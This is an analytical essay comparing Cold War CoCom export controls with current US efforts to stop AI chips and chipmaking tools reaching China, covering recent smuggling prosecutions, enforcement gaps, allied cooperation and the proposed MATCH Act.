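Buying through diverters cost more than buying openly. The traders charged a fee or a percentage of the price, and could charge more if a deal became riskier. The 1985 paper describes the payments as "lucrative, but not outrageous", but doesn't give a typical markup. When the manufacturer itself took part, there may have been no markup. Toshiba Machine's nine-axis machines cost about $4.4 million each, and Wrubel puts their ordinary value at $4 million to $5 million.

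Service was harder to get, because a factory with a smuggled machine could not ask the maker to repair it. Some diverters installed and repaired equipment themselves, but this raised the price and could continue only while they stayed out of prison. At Leningrad, the Soviets at first had direct help from Japanese and Norwegian engineers, who visited repeatedly to set up the machines. They lost this help in 1987, when Japan barred Toshiba Machine from supplying parts or service and Norway ended Kongsberg's support.

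The Soviet system was also wasteful. Ministries often sent the same request through both programmes, and intelligence services sometimes pursued the same product separately. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck plant, military factories, the travel agency Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee had all tried to get the same IBM computer. Soviet buyers pushed up the price by bidding against one another.

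Copying also became less rewarding as chips grew more complex. Soviet engineers had based a processor on Intel's 8080A, but to copy the chips of the mid-1980s, they had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the manufacturing process. Each generation took longer to copy and required more Western equipment.

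## How controlled AI chips reach China

Chinese buyers of AI chips use front companies and shipments through third countries, as Soviet buyers did. They can also rent chips abroad over the internet or hire a foreign factory to make chips of their own design, options the Soviets mostly lacked. Some of these routes are crimes, while others have been legal for most of the time since October 2022.

| Route | How it works | What US rules say |
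|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | A front company buys the chips and sends them to China through a third country | Illegal without a licence |
| Purchase by a Chinese-owned firm outside China | The chips stay abroad but belong to a Chinese group | Since October 2023, exports need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A sale inside the United States is not an export |
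| Remote rental | A Chinese company uses chips in a foreign data centre | Generally allowed until November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to ship chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China |
| Hidden factory customer | A foreign factory makes chips for one firm, which passes them to another | Illegal without a licence if the factory knows, or has reason to know, that the chips are for Huawei |

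### Shell buyers and false papers

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in Texas in 2014. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that the company was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began buying controlled chips from a vacant office suite with a fake address. Over the next seven months, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Wire transfers from China provided more than $50 million to pay for the chips. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025.

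Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in the same investigation. They allege that Gong's workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

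The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against the four members of a Florida group for conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally. The group allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor. The Edge Singapore reports that 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement stopped two later shipments. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes one defendant, Brian Raymond, as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips, in which case the group would not have needed to deceive its supplier.

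In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses Lui of using false paperwork and third countries to send servers to China. An FBI official alleged that the Chinese government was the buyer. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China.

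### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which does not name Supermicro, describes the alleged scheme:

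1. Brokers found customers in China.
2. Liaw and Chang had executives of a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use.
3. Supermicro shipped the machines to Taiwan and on to the Southeast Asian company, often after assembling them in the United States.
4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of these went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They have not said publicly how much of the rest also went there.

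The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy Supermicro's compliance staff. They reused some for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 and is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

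Prosecutors added a fourth person, the Chinese executive Shuwei Shao, to the case on 8 December, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. Shao allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed, helped arrange the servers' shipment to China and used other companies to hide who had ordered them. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that one recipient was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. The Megaspeed allegations are part of the same case, so they should not be added to the $2.5 billion as a separate scheme.

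| Case | Goods | Shipments | First charges or plea | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, exported or attempted | October 2024 to May 2025 | October 2025 | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan charged |
| Tampa | 400 A100s exported; two later shipments stopped | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 | Four people charged |
| Supermicro servers, including Megaspeed | $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw awaiting trial; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
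| Earthmade | More than $300 million of servers | 2023 to 2024 | October 2026 | Lui charged |

### What a seller has to check

American export rules forbid a company from selling a controlled item if it knows the buyer will divert it. "Knowledge" includes being aware that diversion is very likely, and officials can infer knowledge if a seller deliberately avoids finding out. A company that sees warning signs must therefore ask questions before it ships. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance listing warning signs for AI chips, such as a data centre operator that cannot show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it is buying.

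Simple checks could probably have exposed some of the alleged schemes. A visitor to Hao Global's office would have found it empty. The Supermicro intermediary would have had trouble showing that it had enough power to run its servers. If a server with eight chips costs about $400,000, then $2.5 billion buys about 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips, which would draw 35 to 50 megawatts before cooling. A real customer would need a large data centre to run the servers and would lose money every day they sat in a warehouse.

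The people responsible for checking buyers often have little reason to find a problem. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which may sell to distributors, so each company may know only the next buyer. Salespeople also earn more if the sale goes through. The Supermicro indictment alleges that colleagues, including a board member, deceived the company's compliance team.

The Megaspeed case raises the same question about Nvidia. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that when Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer, the company's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure raised no serious concerns, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). New cloud companies often have little revenue, so that alone proves nothing. Unclear ownership is harder to excuse. Since 2023, whether a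 sale needs a licence has depended partly on where the buyer's ultimate parent is based, so a seller that does not know who owns its customer cannot tell whether it needs one.

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of a crime, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, broke the law. But the testimony suggests that "knowledge" is too weak a standard for such sensitive goods, because it penalises sellers for ignoring what they have learned while giving them little reason to investigate further. A rule requiring proof of ownership and of a working data centre before large shipments would be easier to enforce, since prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone knew.

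### Chinese-owned buyers and rented chips

A Chinese group can use chips without bringing them into China. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. Such a purchase can be legal, since chips that stay in the United States have not been exported. The owners could still let engineers in China use them over the internet.

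Renting chips is simpler still. For most of the period since 2022, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia, Japan or the United States, because American law treated computing on the chip as a service rather than an export. The main exception applied when the supplier knew the customer would use the computing for certain military purposes or for weapons of mass destruction.

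In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal described one way to use controlled chips without bringing them into China. Four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives with about 80 terabytes of data per drive. The total, about 4.8 petabytes, would have taken a long time to send over the internet. The engineers used the data to train AI models on about 300 rented servers in a Malaysian data centre, and planned to take the results back to China.

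On paper, the rule of 19 November 2026 largely closed this gap for new shipments to large-scale rental businesses. It is harder to apply than a ban on shipping hardware because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or reseller, much as smugglers buy through front companies. The data centre's operator would have to find out who is behind each large account.

The United States has more influence over rented chips than over smuggled ones. Rented chips remain in a country whose government may cooperate, and the operator can cut off a customer within minutes. Some supervised rental might therefore be better if Chinese developers would otherwise use smuggled chips, but every chip rented to a developer that would otherwise go without weakens the controls.

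### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

The most damaging failure may have involved Huawei's chips rather than Nvidia's. Since 2020 the foreign direct product rule has barred foreign factories that use American tools from knowingly making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

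TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. It traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and halted shipments to that company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and Huawei had all of them. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two dies, and Allen estimated that about three-quarters of the processors would work after this packaging step. Two million dies would yield about 750,000 processors if Huawei could also get enough high-bandwidth memory. Each has roughly 80% of an H100's computing speed, so together they would match about 600,000 H100s.

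The US government responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires factories to presume that an advanced chip with a very large number of transistors is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it. This burden is sensible because a factory cannot easily see who is behind a customer, but it can tell when it is making a huge processor in large numbers. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion.

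### How many chips smugglers have moved

The number of AI chips smuggled into China can only be estimated within a wide range. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They had to rely on scattered evidence, such as press reports about individual sellers and deals.

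The later prosecutions make the bottom of that range look too low. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 contained about 10,000 chips. One scheme would have moved about as many chips in roughly three weeks as the lowest estimate gives for all smuggling in a year.

A rough calculation shows how much 140,000 chips would have mattered in 2024. It measures everything by the computing speed of an H100:

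- **Smuggled chips:** 140,000, if all of them were as fast as an H100.
- **Legal imports:** about 150,000. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold China around a million H20s that year, each with about 15% of an H100's speed.
- **Chinese-designed chips:** about 100,000, assuming that China's designers supplied 300,000 chips, each a third as fast as an H100.

Smuggled chips would then equal 56% of the legal and domestic supply combined, or 36% of the total. Their share of the total would be 4% with 10,000 smuggled chips and 55% with 300,000. If all 140,000 were A100s, which are about a third as fast, the share would be around 15%.

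Smuggling mattered much less for running finished models. The million legal H20s had more than eight times the total memory bandwidth of 140,000 H100s. Some of the "domestic" chips also contained the dies made by TSMC. If Allen's figures are right, those dies could eventually supply more than four times as much computing power as a year of smuggling, based on the median estimate.

### How well the United States enforces the rules

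BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and fewer than 600 employees to oversee all US dual-use exports, not just chips. The Supermicro intermediary spent about 13 times that budget on servers. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the alleged schemes ran. BIS can inspect sites inside China only with the cooperation of China's commerce ministry.

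More inspectors would help only if they tested the hardware. An inspector who just looked around the Supermicro intermediary's warehouse would have seen thousands of servers with plausible serial numbers. Switching on a few at random would have exposed the dummies. Dummies would also go undetected under a chip registry if inspectors checked it only against labels.

Prosecutors have usually acted after the chips had been shipped. Hsu pleaded guilty only about five months after the last Hao Global shipment. The Tampa and Supermicro charges came about ten months after the latest known shipments. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026) dates Earthmade's exports to 2023 and 2024, so at least 21 months passed before Lui's arrest. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the Department of Justice accuses three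 other people of trying to buy chips to ship to China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the indictment includes a purchase order from December 2023, more than two years before the charges of March 2026.

These delays are not long for complicated fraud cases, and Japan took about as long or longer to act on Toshiba Machine. But an AI chip is most valuable in its first few years, so a developer that receives one in 2023 may have got most of the benefit by the time the seller appears in court. The threat of up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break the export control law may deter brokers who live in the United States, but it is a much weaker deterrent for customers in China or fugitives such as Chang and Shao.

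The published cases also cover only a small part of the estimated trade. Dennis puts the total for the four main cases at about $974 million, although this mixes server values with wire payments and attempted sales. At $50,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server's price, that is about 19,000 chips over more than two years, or 14% of the median estimate for 2024 alone. The share would be larger if most of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers went to China.

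Governments in Southeast Asia have begun to act as well. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips. Such help is useful because American prosecutors can usually only punish a shipment after the fact. Officials at the port where the goods change hands can stop it, as Sweden did in 1983 when it seized computers bound for Moscow.

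### Smaller goods, larger installations

In some ways chips are harder to police than the machines CoCom controlled. Toshiba's milling machines were enormous, and the Soviet Union needed only a few. A person can carry an AI chip in one hand, and legitimate customers buy millions a year. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, call the present regime "similarly porous" to CoCom and describe China as "a more adept target" than the Soviet Union.

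A smuggled milling machine was useful by itself, but training a leading AI model takes repeated shipments of chips and enough electricity to run them all. At 700 watts each, 140,000 H100s would need 98 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is enough to make a site housing them all stand out in satellite images and electricity records. Buyers can spread the chips over smaller sites, but that makes the chips less useful for training.

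Large sites are a much bigger problem for smugglers outside China than inside it. An analyst may find a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia, but its owner can lawfully run one, the analyst cannot tell from the building whose chips it holds, and no Chinese court will seize them over a breach of American law. In Malaysia, officials can compare what a company has bought with the power its data centre uses. If a company has imported 50,000 chips but uses almost no electricity, officials have reason to suspect that the chips are elsewhere.

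Control over maintenance and repair gives suppliers less power than it did in the Cold War, when the Soviets could not easily replace the help of Toshiba's engineers. Nvidia does not support smuggled chips, but Reuters found in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing them. A large cluster can also do without a failed chip more easily than a shipyard can do without its only nine-axis milling machine.

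## Keeping allies in the regime

The United States needs other governments to enforce export controls that usually reduce their own companies' sales. Malaysian officials can stop a smuggled server, while American prosecutors could only punish the smugglers later, and Dutch engineers can provide or withhold the repairs that keep a Chinese chip factory running. The table lists five ways the United States has tried to secure other governments' help, from the gentlest to the most coercive.

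| Means | During the Cold War | Since October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat and military alliance | NATO and the US–Japan alliance, both facing the Soviet Union | Strong concern about China in Japan, weaker concern in Europe |
| Aid | The Battle Act of 1951 | No equivalent |
| Concessions on the list | Shorter CoCom lists from 1954 | Waivers for Korean and Taiwanese chip plants in China |
| Access to American goods and markets | Easier licensing for cooperative countries, and trade penalties after the Toshiba–Kongsberg case | Easier licensing for countries with matching controls |
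| Extraterritorial control, which restricts foreign firms' exports from foreign soil | Sanctions on the Siberian gas pipeline in 1982 | The foreign direct product rule, the de minimis rule and the proposed MATCH Act |

A shared threat is the best way to keep allies in the regime because a government that feels endangered polices its own exporters, but Washington cannot create such a threat on demand. CoCom's members belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept the Soviet threat visible. Concern about China varies much more, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes. Japan has a territorial dispute with China, while South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat, and NATO's concern comes largely from China's support for Russia.

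### Aid and the Battle Act

In 1951 Western Europe still relied on American money to rebuild and rearm, which gave Congress leverage. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle of Alabama, required the government to stop aid to any country that knowingly let listed goods go to the Soviet bloc. The cut-off was automatic for arms and nuclear materials, but for other strategic goods, such as oil and machinery for making weapons, the President could continue the aid if stopping it would harm American security.

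Presidents used this discretion and never cut off an ally. In 1952, for example, a Danish shipyard delivered an oil tanker to the Soviet Union under an earlier contract, and President Truman decided to continue aid to Denmark. Ending the aid would have weakened a member of the alliance that the embargo was supposed to strengthen. The threat of losing aid probably still made European officials more careful, since they could not be sure that Congress would tolerate the next exception.

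Aid also gives less leverage as the recipient recovers. By the late 1950s most of Western Europe no longer needed American economic aid. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are rich countries today, so Washington has no aid to withhold if they refuse to restrict exports of chipmaking tools.

### The China list

China entered the Korean War in late 1950. In 1952 the allies set up ChinCom, a sister committee to CoCom, to restrict trade with China. ChinCom's list contained roughly 200 items that members could sell to the Soviet Union but not to China. Officials called this gap the "China differential".

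Controlling exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union became hard to defend after the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953. The Soviet Union could buy the goods and send them to China by rail, so the stricter list mostly added to China's costs. The gap widened in 1954, when CoCom shortened its Soviet list and ChinCom left its China list unchanged. Britain wanted more trade with China, partly for the sake of Hong Kong and Malaya, and Japan wanted to recover an important prewar market. Members made more and more exceptions to the China controls.

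Talks in Paris in May 1957 failed to produce a compromise. Britain then announced that it would apply the same list to China as to the Soviet bloc, and most other members soon did the same. The United States protested but did not punish them. It kept its own near-total embargo on China until the early 1970s, with little help from its allies.

CoCom survived this revolt. Its members still thought the main list protected them, and they abandoned only the part that served an American policy they did not share. Over the following decade Washington mostly accepted their preference for a short list and focused on getting them to enforce it. Lind and Mastanduno judge in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, which suggests that concessions on the list achieved more than the differential had.

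### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law. President Reagan held Moscow responsible and barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The European companies contracted to build the pipeline's turbines used rotors bought from General Electric or made under its licence. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

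European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to ship its compressors, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade. Washington then cut several of the companies off from American goods. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally of Reagan, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and the French foreign minister spoke of "economic warfare". In November 1982 Reagan lifted the sanctions in return for an allied promise to study tighter controls. Krige and Daniels call the dispute the low point of CoCom's history.

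Unequal sacrifice made the quarrel worse. Reagan had lifted the American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers could sell to Moscow while European manufacturers had to give up their contracts. Punishing Moscow for events in Poland was also not why the allies had joined CoCom.

Resentment continued after the sanctions ended. Krige and Daniels quote a 1984 memo from the British computer maker ICL. Its writer complained of American "technological imperialism" and suspected that security controls were also a way to keep American companies ahead of European competitors.

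### How American rules reach a foreign machine

The United States now has two main ways to control a machine that a foreign company makes abroad. The de minimis rule depends on the American parts inside the machine, and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) depends on the American technology used to make it or its components.

Take a hypothetical Dutch lithography machine that costs $60 million and contains $9 million worth of controlled American parts. Under the de minimis rule, the exporter follows these steps:

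1. It identifies the American parts that would need a US licence if someone shipped them to the same destination separately.
2. It divides their value by the price of the machine. Here the result is $9 million ÷ $60 million, or 15%.
3. It compares the result with the limit for that destination. The usual limit is 25%, including for China, and for a few countries such as Iran it is 10%.
4. If the share exceeds the limit, the machine needs a US licence even though it leaves from a Dutch airport.

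With 15% American content, this machine would ordinarily be free of American control. But in October 2023 the United States set the limit at zero for certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, so a single controlled American part is enough to bring one under American control. The rule exempts a machine if the country it comes from already controls it, which gives that country's government a reason to adopt its own control.

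The FDPR can cover the same machine even if its maker removes all $9 million of American parts. The version of December 2024 works roughly as follows:

1. The exporter asks whether American technology or software directly produced the machine, or whether the machine contains a chip from a factory that uses American tools. The hypothetical machine has a control chip from a Taiwanese factory with American etching equipment, so it meets this condition.
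2. The exporter checks the destination and the customer. The rule covers listed types of tool going to China and some other countries, and a wider range of tools going to certain Chinese companies.
3. It checks where the machine is coming from. Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries are exempt, so a machine shipped from the Netherlands needs no US licence under this rule. The same machine shipped from Singapore or Malaysia does.

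Almost every modern machine contains chips, and almost every chip factory uses some American equipment or design software, so the first condition excludes very little. Dutch and Japanese companies remain under their own governments' rules because of the exemption, which Washington can withdraw.

### Do such rules drive out American parts?

A company can escape American control by redesigning its product without American parts, and the satellite industry is the usual example. In 1999, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, the United States began treating commercial communications satellites as munitions. The munitions rules had no de minimis limit, so one controlled American component could bring a whole European satellite under American jurisdiction. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from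 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005 as foreign companies designed out American technology.

These two market shares don't show how much of the loss the controls caused. Demand for communications satellites collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors. The market was also small. If companies worldwide order about twenty large communications satellites a year, four or five orders would move the American share by 22 percentage points. Exchange rates are a weaker explanation, because the euro was worth more in dollars in 2005 than in 1999, which should have made European satellites harder to sell.

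A better test would compare how much market share American manufacturers lost abroad and at home. The rules burdened foreign buyers more than American ones, so if the rules caused most of the loss, manufacturers should have lost much more abroad.

The behavior of European manufacturers is more convincing evidence than the market shares. The French-Italian company now called Thales Alenia Space developed satellites without controlled American parts and sold them to customers who wanted to use cheap Chinese rockets. It had little reason to advertise the absence of these parts except to escape the American rules. The controls therefore probably caused part of the lost market share, though nobody has shown that they caused most of it.

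Toolmakers would find redesign much harder. ASML's lithography machines use light sources from its own subsidiary in San Diego, and even if ASML replaced the American parts, the machines would still contain chips that could trigger the rule. A strict rule also gives toolmakers less reason to attempt a partial redesign. Under a 25% limit, a toolmaker can escape control by cutting its American content from 30% to 24%. When a single chip can trigger the rule, however, it gains little by dropping one American supplier. But anyone who eventually built a complete supply chain without American technology would have a product that Washington could not control, and China has the most to gain from that.

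### How Japan and the Netherlands joined

The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. After October 2022, Washington also wanted to restrict older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, especially immersion machines, which shine the light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns. Chinese factories can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing some layers several times.

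Japan's new rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and required licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September and covered ASML's newer immersion machines, along with some equipment for depositing thin layers of material. Neither government named China as the target. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress", with "hammers in the background". The hammers were extraterritorial controls, which Washington preferred not to use because of the diplomatic damage they would cause.

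In October 2023 the United States set a zero de minimis limit that brought two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, under American licensing when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government began licensing these models itself, so ASML again applied to The Hague instead of Washington. This made Dutch policy stricter but gave the Dutch government back control of the decisions.

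Cooperation still had limits. Japan resisted an American request to restrict chemicals for chipmaking, which are a major Japanese export. South Korean companies followed the American rules, but their government passed no matching controls. Both the Netherlands and Japan also let their companies maintain tools in Chinese factories, including tools they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

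### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress proposed to give the allies a deadline. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out the following procedure, with each period counted from the day the bill becomes law:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools that China and a few other countries cannot adequately make for themselves, and the factories to cut off.
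2. American diplomats immediately start asking allied suppliers to restrict the listed tools and to refuse sales and servicing to the listed factories.
3. By day 150, the departments certify for each ally either that it has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security.
4. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps towards matching the controls.
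5. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department extends American controls to that ally's tools and requires licences for servicing, which it would normally refuse.
6. The department can lift these controls if the ally later adopts its own, and must restore them if the ally weakens them.

The countrywide ban exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's. The list of tools must include all immersion DUV machines. For many other tools, the test is whether China and the other target countries can meet 75% of their own demand with machines of comparable quality.

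This is a sensible test of foreign availability, but the bill applies it as of the day it becomes law. If the bill is read literally, a tool that Chinese companies learn to make in 2030 would still qualify for the list.

In the U.S. House, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a milder version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
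|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Latest deadline, with extension | 240 days | 300 days |
| What triggers American controls on allied tools | Officials certify that diplomacy with a particular ally has failed | Officials do not certify that all allies have adopted the controls |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

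The triggers could matter more than the number of days. Under the Senate bill, the American controls follow only if officials formally declare that diplomacy has failed, so an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could protect the allies by delaying that declaration, though it would be breaking a legal deadline. Under the House version, the controls follow unless officials can certify that diplomacy has succeeded, so inaction would expose the allies to them.

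#### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that controls by one country mostly move sales to another. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, states that American restrictions are stricter than those of allies and that allied companies fill the orders American companies have to refuse. Ricketts also wants to restrict the most important tools across all of China, because buyers can use front companies to get around bans on particular companies.

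Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the same release, says that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and America's third largest. These rankings show how much trade is at stake, but they do not show that Dutch and Japanese sales replaced American ones. Testing that would require checking, for particular kinds of tool, whether allied sales rose after the United States banned its own. The argument is plausible for tools that several companies make, such as etching and deposition equipment, but much weaker for advanced lithography, because no American company makes a competing machine.

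The case for restricting servicing is stronger. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill, points out that DUV machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and says that ending this help could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. If so, servicing would give suppliers some power over machines they have already delivered, as IBM's spare parts did in the 1970s. But the group has an interest in a dramatic estimate, and Chinese engineers would presumably learn to do some of the repairs.

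#### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and would hurt chip companies across Europe. He said that if Congress passed it, the Dutch would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

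The next day ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the extraterritorial provisions, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned to raise the matter with other EU trade ministers on 30 November. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that major EU countries and the Commission supported the Dutch. In early December the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

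IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's potential lost sales at up to $9 billion. China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025, and ASML expected about a fifth in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. That may be true, but China already spends heavily on replacing foreign tools, and it is unclear how much the limits would speed this up.

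The Dutch could also make the complaint that Europeans made about grain in 1982. It is hard to ask ASML to give up Chinese customers after Washington opened the way for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Congress has partly answered this objection by pairing the MATCH Act with a bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

#### Where the bill stands

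The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports it. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act and two other chip bills. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) confirmed in August that the Senate's version contained all three. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in one is much more likely to become law.

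Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). By then the negotiators had softened the servicing rules so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban.

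The bill's passage was still uncertain on 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad and thought it might be postponed to the following year. Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington that week to lobby against the bill.

If the bill passes, the Dutch could try to defy Washington as in 1982 and tell ASML to keep delivering. This would be riskier for ASML than it was for the turbine makers, because nearly everything ASML sells depends on American components. But Washington would also find ASML hard to punish, because only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed by the factories that produce Nvidia's chips. A penalty that seriously damaged ASML would reduce the supply of American AI chips. Since each side can hurt the other badly, a negotiated settlement seems more likely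 than open defiance.

### Trade with China and the threat of retaliation

CoCom's members had much less trade to lose than the allies needed for AI chip controls on China. Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, was at most 10% of their total trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, and they still quarrelled over it. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of South Korea's SK Hynix has said that if the company gave up the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."

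China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, some of which go into chips and military equipment. On 3 July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rules on chipmaking tools, Beijing announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium. In December 2024, the day after Washington expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

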